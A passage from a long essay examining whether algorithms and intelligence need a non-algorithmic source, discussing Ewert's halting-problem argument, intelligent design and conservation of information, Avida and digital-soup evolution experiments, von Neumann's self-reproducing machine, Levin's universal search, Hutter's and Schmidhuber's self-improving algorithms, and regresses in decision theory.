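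Ewert says that the proof about the halting problem is well known, but that this consequence is "basically original to me". He needs the further claim that a designer can produce only what it can verify, because the proof is about what a program can correctly decide and his premise is about what a designer can produce. His conclusions depend on this claim, which needs to be tested separately.

In *Programmer*, an excerpt from the chapter, Ewert draws three conclusions from the premise: AI will never match human cognitive ability, AI systems won't build ever more intelligent successors, and the human mind has a "transcendent origin". The argument for the third is that evolution by random mutation and natural selection is computationally very simple. If it had produced the human mind, a weak halting detector would have produced a far more powerful one, which step 3 rules out.

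Ewert was sceptical about evolution long before he wrote the chapter. In the interview he says he used to take apart computer simulations of it. A famous one, from Richard Dawkins's *The Blind Watchmaker*, produces the sentence "Methinks it is like a weasel" by favouring whichever phrases are closest to that sentence. Ewert objects that the programmer supplied the answer in advance, and Dawkins himself said the example was misleading in this respect. In another simulation, which searched for efficient networks connecting a set of points, Ewert found that the code overrode the random number of points and restricted where they could be. He says such fine-tuning is very common. If he is right about these programs, they succeeded partly because of their programmers, but it doesn't follow that every search owes its success to a more intelligent designer.

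### Where the series ends

In the regress from *AI is not enough*, an earlier algorithm can be much simpler than the ones it leads to, so the series could begin with something very simple. In Ewert's series, by contrast, each algorithm has to be more powerful than the one it produces, so a first algorithm would have to be the most powerful of all. His interviewer, Pat Flynn, raised the possibility of an immense algorithm that simply exists. Ewert replied that we would have much the same problem, because we would still have to ask where it came from.

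We can ask this about a non-computational intelligence too. Ewert describes it as one for which the halting problem is "no obstacle". That might explain how it could design a human mind, but not why it exists. Flynn connected it with the traditional idea of God, and many theists hold that God exists necessarily and so needs no cause. Ewert agreed that his argument points firmly in that direction. But then the last step depends on a reason why an algorithm always needs a source and this intelligence doesn't, which the halting problem can't supply.

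Being non-algorithmic also isn't enough to escape the halting problem completely. Suppose a computer can consult an oracle that correctly answers whether any ordinary program halts. The computer still can't decide whether every program that uses the same oracle halts, because such a program could run the computer's decision procedure on itself and then do the opposite of the result. A stronger oracle could settle these cases, but the same problem would arise for programs that use the stronger oracle. If step 3 applied to everything that detects halting, each oracle would therefore need a more powerful source, and the series would continue. Ewert has to limit step 3 to algorithms or suppose that the series ends in something quite unlike an oracle.

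### Designers that rise and designers that fall

Ewert compares his argument with Penrose's. By his account, Penrose saw that if the human mind were an algorithm, it would have to be an extremely sophisticated one, and asked where such an algorithm could have come from. Penrose concluded that the mind is not an algorithm, while Ewert concluded that it is an algorithm with a non-algorithmic source. Penrose's view therefore implies that something non-algorithmic happens whenever a mathematician grasps certain truths, but Ewert's allows that everything non-algorithmic could have happened before there were any mathematicians.

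Ewert thus agrees with the Finger of God reply about where the non-algorithmic step belongs, but disagrees about what comes after it. The commenter thinks each designer can be more capable than the last, so the original intelligence could be quite modest, provided that it could design something slightly better. Ewert holds that each algorithmic designer is less capable than whatever produced it, so people rank below the origin, the AI systems they build rank below people, and anything those systems design will rank lower still.

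Ewert's view therefore has something in common with the view that every advance needs help from outside. On his view, people can build better and better AI without new non-algorithmic input, so long as it remains less capable than they are. But nothing more intelligent than people could come from them or their machines unless the original intelligence acted again. Flynn suggested in the interview that God could create beings of gradually increasing intelligence, and that this would be consistent with the argument because the ultimate intelligence was there from the start, and Ewert agreed. Each increase would be a new contribution from the non-algorithmic source, much as the post's author believed. Of the two versions, only the commenter's allows a single step to lead to unlimited growth.

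If step 3 were false, Ewert could still defend a non-algorithmic origin in another way. He told Flynn that he was working on a book called *Get Your Own Dirt*, after a joke in which scientists tell God that they too can create life. When they pick up some dirt to show him, he tells them to get their own. Ewert argues that even if evolution can do everything its supporters claim, we still have to explain why the world is one in which evolution works. This argument doesn't require designers to be more capable than what they design, so it is compatible with the commenter's rising chain. But to show that the origin was non-algorithmic, he would also have to explain why the starting point couldn't have been simple physical laws, which a computer might be able to simulate.

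## The view that no step has to be non-algorithmic

The commenter who proposed the Finger of God actually thought intelligence needs no non-algorithmic source. When *AI is not enough* asked where a program's rules come from, the commenter traced them back. Programmers write the rules, using whatever complicated algorithms their brains run. Culture and biological evolution produced those brains, and evolution depends on chemistry and physics. The further back we go, the less the algorithms have to do with intelligence. The series ends with the basic laws of nature, which, so far as anyone knows, are algorithmic and just are what they are.

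The regress argument assumes that every algorithm had to be found. This is plausible for a sorting program, but the commenter holds that the laws of nature did not have to be found. On this view, the regress ends in something unintelligent, but that doesn't make it non-algorithmic. The post's author conceded that the argument fails in this case but added that "just being there" is not an algorithm, as if the existence of the laws could serve as the non-algorithmic step. But existing isn't a process, so we can't sensibly ask whether a Turing machine could reproduce it.

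Another commenter objected that laws aren't algorithms either, since a law describes what happens rather than giving a procedure for calculating it. That is true, but the argument depends on whether a Turing machine could calculate what the laws describe, which, as we saw earlier, is an open question in physics. If some chemical reaction in early cells turned out to be uncomputable, the first commenter would be wrong about the actual history. Even then, no step would *have* to be non-algorithmic if an algorithm could have done the same job. Experiments on ordinary computers can support this weaker claim, because everything in them is algorithmic, normally including the "random" numbers.

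The mirrored argument mentioned earlier, that non-algorithms also have to be found and so must begin with an algorithm, started as a test. Its author suggested checking whether a general argument against something can also prove the opposite. If we accept both versions, the first algorithm came from a non-algorithm, which came from an earlier algorithm, and so on without end. To avoid this regress, we have to allow that something existed or happened without anything having found it. This could just as well be a simple algorithm as the undetermined event that the post's author suggested.

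### Evolution as an algorithm

The most important step in the commenter's chain is evolution, because that is where intelligence is supposed to come from something that has none. John Locke argued in 1690 that matter and motion could never produce thought, so if anything has existed for ever, it must be a thinking being. In *Evolution as Algorithm*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1995) says Darwin completely destroyed this argument. He quotes an anonymous reviewer who complained in 1867 that, according to Darwin, one can make a perfect and beautiful machine without knowing how to make it. Dennett thinks the reviewer understood Darwin exactly and was wrong only to find the idea absurd.

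In The New York Review of Books, a review of Dennett's work lists the three features he thinks make a process algorithmic. The process can run in any material, each step is simple enough for an idiot or a cogwheel to carry out, and whatever the process does, it does without fail. It can include random events, so its results may be unpredictable. Natural selection seems to fit. Organisms copy themselves with small variations, some variants leave more offspring than others, and the process repeats in the next generation. None of this requires anyone to understand what makes a good eye or a good brain.

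These conditions are rather easy to meet. A river wearing down a valley might meet them, so meeting them doesn't show that evolution is a computation in any interesting sense. But the view that no step has to be non-algorithmic requires only that a computer be able to carry out the same kind of process with the same sort of results.

Dennett uses the word "skyhook" for a power that would have to come from a mind at the start. A "crane" speeds up natural selection but is itself a product of it. Human culture would be an example, since a useful idea can spread within a few years, while a useful gene takes many generations. The non-algorithmic intelligence in *AI is not enough* is a skyhook. A brain that designs programs is a crane, and so is a program that designs better programs. According to Dennett, critics of Darwin have repeatedly looked for skyhooks and found cranes instead.

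He goes too far in saying that Darwin completely destroyed Locke's argument. Locke was also writing about sense and perception, and someone could accept that selection produces good problem-solvers but doubt that it explains consciousness. But only the problem-solving matters for the regress argument.

Turing had proposed imitating this process on a computer. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he suggested writing a program that is like a child's mind, rather than an adult's, and then educating it. We would probably have to try several such child machines. Turing compared the structure of the machine to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped this would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds a weakness can often think of a change that would fix it. Turing's proposal explains how a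 program could become intelligent without anyone writing all the intelligence into it, but not where the experimenter came from. To explain that, we still need something like natural selection, which can select among variants without understanding anything.

### Von Neumann's threshold

The mathematician John von Neumann worried about a general objection to any such process in lectures he gave in 1949, published after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). He noted that a machine that makes another machine seems to need a complete description of it, plus rules for building it. The maker should therefore be more complicated than what it makes, as a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it turns out. But living things are descended from much simpler ones. Von Neumann remarked that each conclusion seems obvious given the right examples, though the two contradict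 each other.

He tried to resolve this by describing a machine that could reproduce. It floats among a large supply of simple parts, such as girders, switches and devices for joining and cutting. The machine has three components:

- A builds any machine from a coded description, and uses up the description as it does so;
- B takes a description and makes two copies of it;
- C controls the other two. It gets B to copy the description, gets A to build a machine from one of the copies, and attaches the other copy to the new machine.

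If we give this machine a description of itself, it produces another machine just like it, complete with a description. None of the three components can do this alone. The design isn't circular, because A, B and C work the same way whatever the description is, so we can finish designing them before we write the description of the whole.

If we also add a description of another device, D, the machine builds a copy of itself that has D as well. A random change in the description of A, B or C usually leaves the offspring unable to reproduce. But a change in the description of D is a primitive form of heritable mutation, because the offspring gets a slightly different device and passes it on to its own descendants.

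Von Neumann concluded that a machine needs a certain number of parts before it can make machines as complicated as itself or more so, a process that can become "explosive". Machines with fewer parts can only make machines simpler than themselves. He guessed that the number was in the millions, but admitted that he had no good estimate.

The self-reproducing machine refutes the claim that a maker must always be more complicated than its product, but it gives less support to the claim that complexity can grow. Von Neumann accepted that a description of a machine is as complicated as the machine itself, so when the offspring has an extra device, that complexity was already in the description. Anything really new has to come from changes to the description, and he didn't show that random changes would lead to better devices. He also said he couldn't yet define "complication" properly. *Self-Reference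 in Large Language Models* (2026), which applies his threshold to self-improving AI, therefore overstates his result when it says he proved that systems above the threshold can have more complex descendants.

*The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* replaces "complication" with an exact measure called generation rank. It proves that this rank usually falls from parent to offspring and that a threshold exists. But the theory is about whether offspring can reproduce as well as their parents, and a bacterium can do that without being intelligent.

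### Avida

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used a system called Avida to test whether random changes and selection can build something complicated. Its "organisms" are computer programs that copy themselves with occasional mistakes and compete for processing time. Each population started with 3,600 identical copies of a program the researchers had written. The program had 50 instructions, of which 15 did the copying and 35 did nothing.

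This ancestor couldn't perform any logical functions. A descendant that evolved one got more processing time and so copied itself faster. The researchers rewarded nine functions. The easiest multiplied a program's speed by 2 and the hardest, called EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings of 32 binary digits and outputs 1 wherever they agree and 0 wherever they differ. The only logical instruction available was "nand", which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. Performing EQU takes at least five nands, plus instructions that move the data to the right places. The shortest EQU program the researchers managed to write had 19 instructions.

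EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations. The researchers examined one of them closely, in which EQU appeared after 111 genetic changes in the line of descent. The program that first performed it had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them would have destroyed the function. A single mutation had completed the function. The mutation just before that had knocked out a simpler function and cut the program's fitness by more than half, but EQU disappeared when the researchers reversed it.

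They also ran 50 populations in which only EQU earned a reward. None evolved it, even though they produced more different programs on average (21.5 million, compared with 12.2 million in the original experiment). In another 360 populations, the researchers removed the rewards for one or two of the simpler functions, in 36 combinations. EQU evolved in 124 of these populations, or 34%, and at least once with every combination. Evidently, some simpler functions had to be rewarded for EQU to evolve, but no particular one was essential.

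Lenski and colleagues expected people to accuse them of biasing the experiment by rewarding simpler functions. They replied that evolutionary theory requires such rewards, since it says that complex features develop from simpler ones that were already useful. That is a good reply for biology, but for the regress argument we also have to ask where the ancestor program came from, since a person wrote it.

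### Replicators from random code

Later experiments did without the ancestor. *Computational Life* (2024) describes systems that have no explicit goal and start with random programs, none of which can copy itself. The programs interact and can change one another's code, and self-copying programs tend to appear. Whether they appear depends on the programming language. In one very simple language, they are possible but have not appeared so far.

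Two members of the same team and their colleagues then found that the interactions had been less important than they seemed. Self-copying programs needed interaction to spread, but random generation was enough to produce one. In one of these systems, pairs of 64-byte programs are joined, run and separated again. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, developed a direct test for self-copying and found that the first program to pass it appeared after about 5 million programs on average. Generating programs at random took about 29 million, but only about 94,000 when they chose the bytes so that about half of them did something useful.

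In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) combined this sort of beginning with tasks like those in Avida. They started with 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes, written in the machine code of an old processor that has no instruction for multiplying. They divided the programs into 32 groups and gave each group a polynomial to calculate, such as a quadratic or a cubic. A program that got the right answers was more likely to interact with another program, but unlike in Avida, it could copy itself only if it had evolved the code to do so.

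Over a million rounds, programs evolved that could both copy themselves and solve tasks. The first self-copiers needed all 32 bytes for copying, and as they spread, the number of solved tasks fell. More compact ones later took over and had room for calculation. Here too, the harder tasks depended on the easier ones. When the groups were completely separate, they solved nothing harder than first-order polynomials. When 5% of the pairings could be with programs from anywhere, solutions to easy problems spread and became starting points for harder ones. The researchers also tried giving each task its own population of 524,288 programs and rewarding answers for being close. This didn't help much, and these populations solved at most 15 of the simplest tasks.

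So nobody has to write the first self-copying program. People did choose the programming languages and the tasks, and the processor in the last experiment has an instruction that copies a whole block of memory. But when Cicala and colleagues removed it and two related instructions, another method of copying evolved, though much more slowly. These experiments show that a process can start with random code, contain no intelligence, and produce programs that solve problems for which nobody supplied a method. They don't show how life began on Earth, since chemistry isn't a programming language.

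### Is the information supplied in advance?

Advocates of intelligent design say the intelligence is still present in how the researchers set up the experiment. In 2009 Ewert, the mathematician William Dembski and the engineer Robert Marks published an analysis of Avida, arguing that its series of rewards guides the programs towards EQU and so supplies information about how to get there. Dembski and Marks base this argument on a general theory they call conservation of information.

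Suppose a prize is in one of 1,000 boxes. If we open a box at random, our chance of success is 1 in 1,000. Now suppose we can use a map that marks a particular group of ten boxes. With the right map, our chance is 1 in 10. But there are 100 such maps, one for each group of ten, and only one is right. If we choose a map at random and then open one of its ten boxes at random, our chance is 1/100 × 1/10, which is 1 in 1,000 again. The maps don't improve our chance unless we already know something about which one to choose.

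More generally, suppose that a random guess succeeds with probability p, and that the available search methods do no better on average. The probability of picking a method that succeeds with probability q or more is then at most p/q. If it were higher, these good methods alone would bring the average above p. *The Conservation of Information* concludes that finding a successful search always takes at least as much information as completing the original search. This argument has the same structure as the regress, since finding a good search method takes another search, and so on. Dembski wrote in 2022 that natural selection "merely siphons from existing sources" of information and so can't ultimately explain it.

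The theory is closely related to the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. They proved that any two search algorithms do equally well on average over all possible problems. This is because in most possible problems, we can't infer the quality of one solution from the quality of another. For example, if we want the largest number in a table of random numbers, it doesn't help to look near the large ones we have already found.

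The theorems are correct, but SE Gyges points out in *Counting Arguments and AI* that they would matter here only if we drew our problems at random from all possible problems. Real problems have structure, and things that work tend to resemble other things that work. For example, the proteins we use to see red and green are about 96% the same, so it is far easier to get one from the other than to assemble either from scratch.

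The mathematician Olle Häggström had made a similar point about evolution in 2007. Every child has some new mutations, and most children are fine. If the fitness of every possible genome were random and independent of the others, changing one letter of an organism's DNA would be as bad as replacing all of it with random letters. In 2015 the biologist Joe Felsenstein and the computer scientist Tom English replied to Dembski, Ewert and Marks that the average over all searches includes a vast number of processes in which fitter organisms have no advantage. A process in which organisms reproduce, and fitter ones reproduce more, is therefore much better than a typical search. They added that ordinary physics tends to make fitness vary smoothly, since most things affect one another only weakly at a distance.

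In the example of the boxes, the map found in nature isn't random. Moving towards a stronger smell is a good way for an animal to find food, because smells are usually stronger closer to their source. No one has to arrange this separately for each animal.

The Avida results partly support both sides. Populations rewarded only for EQU never evolved it, so the rewards for simpler functions mattered, and in this sense the environment supplied information. But the rewards depended only on a program's output and didn't specify which instructions to use or in what order, and different populations arrived at EQU in very different ways. In *Biocomplexity article by William Dembski scores 2*, a Peaceful Science forum discussion, a contributor recalls a critic of evolutionary algorithms who insisted that one such algorithm only returned what its programmers had put in, but who failed to find the solution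 it had found.

Dembski can still ask why we live in a world where fitness varies smoothly. In a 2025 post, *Nature's Missing Law of Information*, he says conservation of information helps identify the ultimate sources of order in nature. In *Irreducible Intelligence*, a January 2026 episode of Intelligent Design the Future, he said the information has only three possible sources: it was there from the start, it arose by brute chance, or it came from an irreducible intelligence. Someone who holds that no step has to be non-algorithmic can accept the first. To rule it out with the p/q argument, Dembski would need to know how probable the various possible laws of nature are, and nobody does. We have no reason to think anything chose the laws by a random search.

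### Penrose's doubt about selection

Penrose accepts natural selection, but in *The Emperor's New Mind* he doubts that it could have produced an algorithm for mathematical insight. He argues that selection acts only on what an algorithm does, not on the ideas behind it, and that it is hard to tell whether an algorithm is valid from its outputs. He also argues that the slightest change to a program usually makes it useless, so selection would have little to improve. In *Shadows of the Mind* he adds that a talent for advanced mathematics would have been no use to our remote ancestors. He thinks selection favoured a general, non-algorithmic ability to understand things, which we can now apply to mathematics.

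The Avida experiment is evidence against the first two points. Selection acted only on outputs and copying speed, but it produced programs that performed EQU correctly. Of the 111 changes that led to EQU in the population studied, 48 made no difference to fitness and 45 improved it. These are the changes that survived, though, and most mutations in Avida are harmful or neutral. Avida's language is also unusually tolerant of mutations, because jumps within a program depend on matching patterns rather than numbered addresses. So Penrose is right that mutations ruin many programs, but this depends on how the programs are written. Brains may be more like the tolerant ones, since someone who loses a few neurons can usually still add.

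The point about our ancestors doesn't support Penrose's view either. If selection could favour a general non-algorithmic ability because it helped people to make traps and shelters, it could favour a general learning algorithm for the same reason. Mathematics could then be a by-product that people developed over thousands of years by writing down their findings and correcting one another. Penrose would object that no algorithm could be as reliable as mathematical understanding, but this objection repeats the Gödelian argument. If mathematicians are fallible, selection only had to produce an algorithm good enough to learn mathematics and detect many of its own mistakes.

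The Avida programs are very far from doing what mathematicians do, though. The experiment shows that selection can overcome the obstacles Penrose describes in a simple case. To judge how selection produced human brains, we have to rely on other evidence, such as fossils and comparisons between animals' brains.

### Stopping at the laws of nature

If evolution explains intelligence and physics explains evolution, the laws of physics still need explaining. We may one day explain them by deeper laws, but we could then ask what explains those. The post's author thought it absurd to stop at the laws of physics, because they would be arbitrary. A commenter replied that the universe had no goals, so there is no reason to expect that anything selected its laws. This reply doesn't explain why there are any laws, or why they allow stars, chemistry and evolution. On the view that no step has to be non-algorithmic,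 these may be facts with no further explanation.

That can seem unsatisfying, but are the alternatives any better? David Hume raised this question in his *Dialogues concerning Natural Religion* (1779). His character Philo says that if the order in the material world needs a cause, so does the order in the mind of its designer. If we explain that mind by another, we will have to explain the other mind too. If we are willing to stop at an unexplained mind, he asks, "Why not stop at the material world?"

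*The “who designed the designer?” objection to design arguments* examines several answers. Some philosophers appeal to God's necessary existence, or say that God has no parts and so has no complexity to explain. The paper replies that even if we can infer a designer from the order in nature, we can't infer that the designer has these attributes. William Lane Craig says that any mind is simple because it is immaterial. The paper objects that he assumes minds are immaterial, and that something without physical parts could still be complex in other ways.

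But the paper also criticises the modern version of Hume's objection, which Richard Dawkins popularised. Dawkins argues that a designer clever enough to create living things would have to be extremely complex. According to the paper, this confuses being sophisticated with having many parts. A mind might be able to do very difficult things without a complicated structure.

Hume asked for a reason to take one more step before stopping, and his question doesn't depend on Dawkins's claim about complexity. The alternatives in this debate don't give a very good reason. The post's author believed in a deeper order but acknowledged that it is mysterious. An undetermined event would be at least as arbitrary as the laws. As another commenter said, every position faces the problem of the first cause, so it can't count against only one of them.

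A being that had to exist would be a better place to stop than laws that might have been different. We would then need to show that there is such a being, and that neither the laws nor something equally unintelligent beneath them could be necessary instead. We would also need to show why a necessary being couldn't be algorithmic, since necessity and computability are different things. For example, 2 + 2 = 4 is usually thought to be a necessary truth, and a computer can work it out.

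## Does finding an algorithm always take an earlier algorithm?

In the discussion of *AI is not enough*, one commenter doubted that anybody could create an AI by generating and testing every string of bits, because there are far too many strings of even 1,000 bits and an AI might need more. Another commenter answered that there are better methods, such as generating only strings that obey the grammar of a programming language, or assembling new programs from pieces of old ones. The post's author replied that something would have to select these methods too, which leads back to the regress of selectors mentioned earlier.

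This selection regress conflates the question of where the first algorithm came from with the question of whether each new algorithm needs a new chooser. We can answer the second question without answering the first.

The program that picks the fastest of thousands of sorting methods can pick only from a list that somebody had to write. To answer the author properly, we need a program whose list leaves nothing out.

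### Universal search

The computer scientist Leonid Levin described one in 1973. As Levin recalls, he was excited by Andrei Kolmogorov's use of Turing's universal machine to define how much information something contains. He noticed that a similar construction gives an algorithm for search problems that is as fast as any other, up to a constant factor. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, explains how it works:

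1. Write every possible program as a string of 0s and 1s, in a code where no program is the beginning of another.
2. Run all the programs in parallel, and give a program of length L a fraction 1/2^L of the time.
3. Whenever a program produces an output, test it with a verifier, which is a procedure that checks whether a proposed solution works.
4. Stop when an output passes.

The condition on the code ensures that the fractions add up to no more than 1. A computer can't start infinitely many programs at once, so it works in phases. In phase i, it runs every program shorter than i bits for 2^i/2^L steps, starting from the beginning each time. Each phase doubles the time for each program and adds some longer ones. Many programs never stop, but they use only their own share of the time, so the search doesn't have to solve the halting problem.

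Suppose a 20-bit program can solve our problem in 1,000 steps, including the time to check the answer. The search gives it one step in every 2^20, or 1,048,576, so the search finishes within about 1.05 billion steps. If the search works in phases, the program gets 1,024 steps in phase 30, which is enough, and the phases up to then take at most about 2.1 billion steps in total. A computer that performs a billion steps a second would need a second or two. Nobody needs to know beforehand that the program exists.

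In general, the search takes at most 2^L times as long as the program needs to run and have its answer checked, a factor that depends on the program but not on the size of the problem. In *On Optimal Inverters*, Chen and Flum state the more general result that for every algorithm that computes a function, there is an optimal way of working backwards from an output to an input that produces it. Every problem with checkable answers has this form, since solving it means finding an input that makes the verifier output "yes".

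Any better way to search is also a program, so universal search is already running it. Hutter uses this to compare two versions of the search. A crude version gives half its time to the first program on the list, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third, and so on. The millionth program gets 1/2^1,000,000 of the time, while a more careful version gives it a far larger share, roughly one part in a trillion. Yet the crude version is at most a fixed factor slower than the careful one, whichever program turns out to be the right one, because the careful version is itself on the crude version's list.

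The same applies to a program that chooses search methods, or one that chooses such programs. They are all on the list already, and none needs a separate chooser.

### What the constant costs

Each extra bit in the program doubles the search time. At a billion steps a second, finding a program that runs in 1,000 steps would take about 13 days if it is 40 bits long and about 36,500 years if it is 60 bits long. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, therefore says that self-improvement by this method is guaranteed to work in theory but infeasible in practice. Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, asked whether one could replace the exponential factor with a polynomial one. If the factor grew as the square of the program's length, for example, it would be 3,600 for a 60-bit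 program instead of about a billion billion.

We can also shorten the search by choosing a language in which useful programs are short. This takes some knowledge of which programs are likely to be useful, and by the no-free-lunch theorems no choice helps with every possible problem. But the search can get this knowledge from its own earlier successes. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a version that stores the program that solved each task. On the next task it spends half its time on programs that begin with the latest stored solution and half on fresh ones. Programs can also change the probabilities with which the search tries their later instructions, so it looks for better ways to search as well as for solutions. After practising on simpler tasks, a system of this kind learned to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle for any number of discs, although the solution for n discs takes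 at least 2^n − 1 moves.

A language model can also supply this kind of knowledge. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) adapts Levin's guarantees to searches that use a language model instead of a universal Turing machine, which required entirely different proofs. If the model's first suggestions are usually sensible, the search can skip nearly all the strings that plain universal search would have to try. The algorithms that AI systems have found recently came from selective searches like this.

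So *AI is not enough* would be right to say that a practical search needs a good starting point. But that claim is about speed, whereas the selection regress was supposed to show that an algorithm couldn't do the choosing at all.

### Why the search needs a verifier

The author also objected that an algorithm that runs all possible algorithms doesn't solve any problem, because we still have to select the one that does. Another commenter added that such a procedure runs every *program*, including those that never stop, and that no algorithm can sort these from the rest. That is true, but when we can check answers, we only have to recognise a good one when it appears, without picking out the good programs in advance.

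The commenter's example was 3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science. For example, a party might have a list of conditions, each with three parts joined by "or", such as "Ann comes, or Bob stays away, or Cal comes". The task is to find a guest list that satisfies every condition. With 100 possible guests there are 2^100 guest lists, but checking any one of them against the conditions is quick.

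Computer scientists count an algorithm as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Nobody knows whether P = NP, that is, whether we can solve every problem in polynomial time if we can check its solutions in polynomial time. The commenter pointed out that if P = NP, we can already write down an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in polynomial time, even without knowing the fast method. We run all programs in parallel and check every guest list that any of them produces. If the fast program is 500 bits long, our search may be 2^500 times slower than that program. This factor is enormous, but it doesn't grow with the number of guests, so the running time is still polynomial.

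The commenter admitted to skipping some details. For example, if no guest list satisfies the conditions, the search goes on forever, so we would need another way to recognise impossible cases. But when a solution exists, the search finds it without anyone having chosen a method for finding it.

This doesn't work without a verifier because, as Hutter says, a program can output anything. A program that prints "everyone comes" is very short, so its answer would be among the first to appear. If we couldn't check it, we would have no reason to prefer a later one. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter compares running all short programs with the monkeys who eventually type Shakespeare. He says the difficult part is selecting the best output, especially since the selection must also finish in limited time.

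The author could now ask who chooses the verifier. But one verifier is enough for all the algorithms we might try on a problem. If the problem is well defined, we don't have to choose the verifier separately, because an exact statement of the problem already specifies what counts as a solution. The author has a better point about problems that aren't well defined in this sense, such as "Design a more intelligent machine". There, somebody has to decide what the search should look for, although that person may be running an algorithm too.

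### Proofs instead of tests

For some problems, checking an answer seems to take about as long as working it out. Hutter's example is multiplying two large matrices (tables of numbers). Universal search doesn't help with these problems because it would have to check a huge number of wrong answers. Hutter's *An effective Procedure for Speeding up Algorithms* (2001) introduced an algorithm that looks for proofs about programs instead of testing their outputs.

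We give it an exact specification of the problem, such as a slow program that solves it, and it then does three things in parallel:

- With 10% of its time it goes through all possible proofs in a formal system. It looks for proofs that some program always gives the same results as the specification and never takes longer than a stated time limit.
- With another 10% it works out what these limits are for the particular input.
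- With the remaining 80% it runs whichever proven program has the lowest limit so far.

Hutter proves that for any program p with such a proof, the total time is at most

5 × (p's time limit) + d × (the time it takes to calculate that limit) + c

where d and c depend on p but not on the input. When the limit is easy to calculate and the input is large, the first term is the only one that matters, so the algorithm is about five times slower than the best program with a proof. With universal search, the corresponding factor was over a million for a program of only 20 bits.

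The standard method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ steps, and a known faster method takes time that grows as n^2.81. Suppose there is an undiscovered method whose time grows only as n² log n, along with a proof that it works. Then Hutter's algorithm, which we can write today, multiplies sufficiently large matrices in time that grows at that same rate.

However, the constant c grows exponentially with the length of the proof. For a proof of 1,000 bits, Hutter's bound on c is over 10^300 steps. He calls the constants "tremendous". He thinks the need for proofs is often only a weak restriction, since computer scientists who invent an algorithm for a well-specified problem usually prove that it works. For poorly specified problems, he says the result doesn't help at all.

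The part of Hutter's algorithm that searches for proofs never changes, but Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can replace all its software, including its proof searcher. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher that uses a form of universal search. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code and whatever its designers know about the environment. They also include a utility function, a formula that scores the machine's future success and accounts for the time it spends searching. The machine looks for new code together with a proof that switching to it now would lead to higher utility than carrying on as before. When it finds both, it switches. So it can make the completely fresh start that the post's author thought impossible for a seed AI, if it first proves that this would be worthwhile.

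The proof already allows for the machine finding an even better change later, because "carrying on as before" includes that possibility. If the new code affects how the machine will make later changes, the proof has to cover this as well. Schmidhuber therefore says that all the "meta-levels" collapse into one, so the machine doesn't need a second searcher to judge the first, or a third to judge the second.

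He calls the resulting changes globally optimal, but they are optimal only relative to the machine's axioms, utility function and current proof searcher, and only if the axioms are consistent. The machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove useful, whether because its axioms are too weak or because it runs out of time. Some proofs should be easy. For example, if the machine can double the speed of part of its proof searcher, it may be able to prove that this is worth the short time the change takes. But one can construct environments in which it could never prove any change useful.

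Schmidhuber replies that people couldn't do much in such a case either. This isn't quite right, because people often adopt improvements without a proof, for instance after testing a new program on a few thousand examples. A Gödel machine could do the same only if its axioms allowed it to prove that programs with good test results are worth adopting on average.

### Deciding how to decide

Economists and philosophers discuss a similar regress about how to make decisions. Suppose you can have either $100 or a prize that depends on a 500-digit number, which pays $200 if the number isn't prime and nothing if it is. You have all the information you need to choose correctly, but working out the answer takes effort, so you first have to decide whether to try. You could use a calculator, look for a shortcut or buy a book of algorithms. You may not know which is best, so you have to decide how to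 decide, then decide how to decide that, and so on.

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, asks whether a model of such a person can be complete. Level 0 contains the available actions. Level 1 adds all the procedures for choosing among them, level 2 adds procedures for choosing among the options at level 1, and so on. Lipman looks for a fixed point, a set of options that already includes every way of thinking about its own options. If one exists, the regress stops there, because another level adds nothing.

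The levels 0, 1, 2 and so on don't generally reach a fixed point, even if we combine all of them. For example, a procedure might do a calculation that first becomes available at level 1, then one that first becomes available at level 2, and so on without end. It uses every level, so it doesn't belong to any of them. A procedure with only two steps can also fall outside every level if the first step has infinitely many possible results and each result leads to a calculation at a different level.

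The sequence does converge if each calculation has only finitely many possible results and draws on finitely many aspects of the person's uncertainty, and each procedure has a limit on its number of steps. Every procedure then appears at some finite level. Lipman notes that the number of steps is limited if the person has a deadline and each calculation takes at least some minimum time. A real computer with finite memory and a deadline seems to meet all these conditions. Lipman proves that even without them, continuing the sequence beyond all the finite levels still reaches a fixed point, provided there is some limit, possibly infinite, on how much information a single calculation can use.

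The economist climbs through the levels to describe the options of the person in the model. The person doesn't have to do this and simply takes the option that looks best, even if it looks best for bad reasons. Lipman's result therefore shows that the regress doesn't make this kind of model inconsistent, but it doesn't provide a method for choosing well.

The regress still worries people who want to know when it is rational to stop thinking. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) treats it as a paradox that needs a solution, and Mongin's *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?* considers it as a possible reason to doubt that optimising is always rational. But a program or a person can stop and choose without having justified the decision to stop. The selection regress was about whether an algorithm can choose, and it can do that without completely justifying every choice.

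### Problems with no fastest program

The best argument for the other side comes from the computer scientist Manuel Blum, who proved in 1967 that some functions have no fastest program, or even a nearly fastest one. *Ten Years of Speedup* (van Emde Boas, 1975) gives the exact statement. For any computable amount of speed-up, however large, there is a computable function f, defined for every input, such that every program for f can be replaced by another that is faster by that amount, with at most finitely many exceptions. If the speed-up is exponential, for example, the original program takes at least 2^t steps on inputs where the faster one takes t. So if the original takes a billion steps on some large input, the faster one typically takes fewer than 30. The faster program can be sped up in the same way, and so on forever.

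Hartmanis and Hopcroft, in *An Overview of the Theory of Computational Complexity*, point out that for some functions a new computer gives no advantage over an old one, however much faster it is. For any program run on the new computer, another program would compute the same function faster even on the old one.

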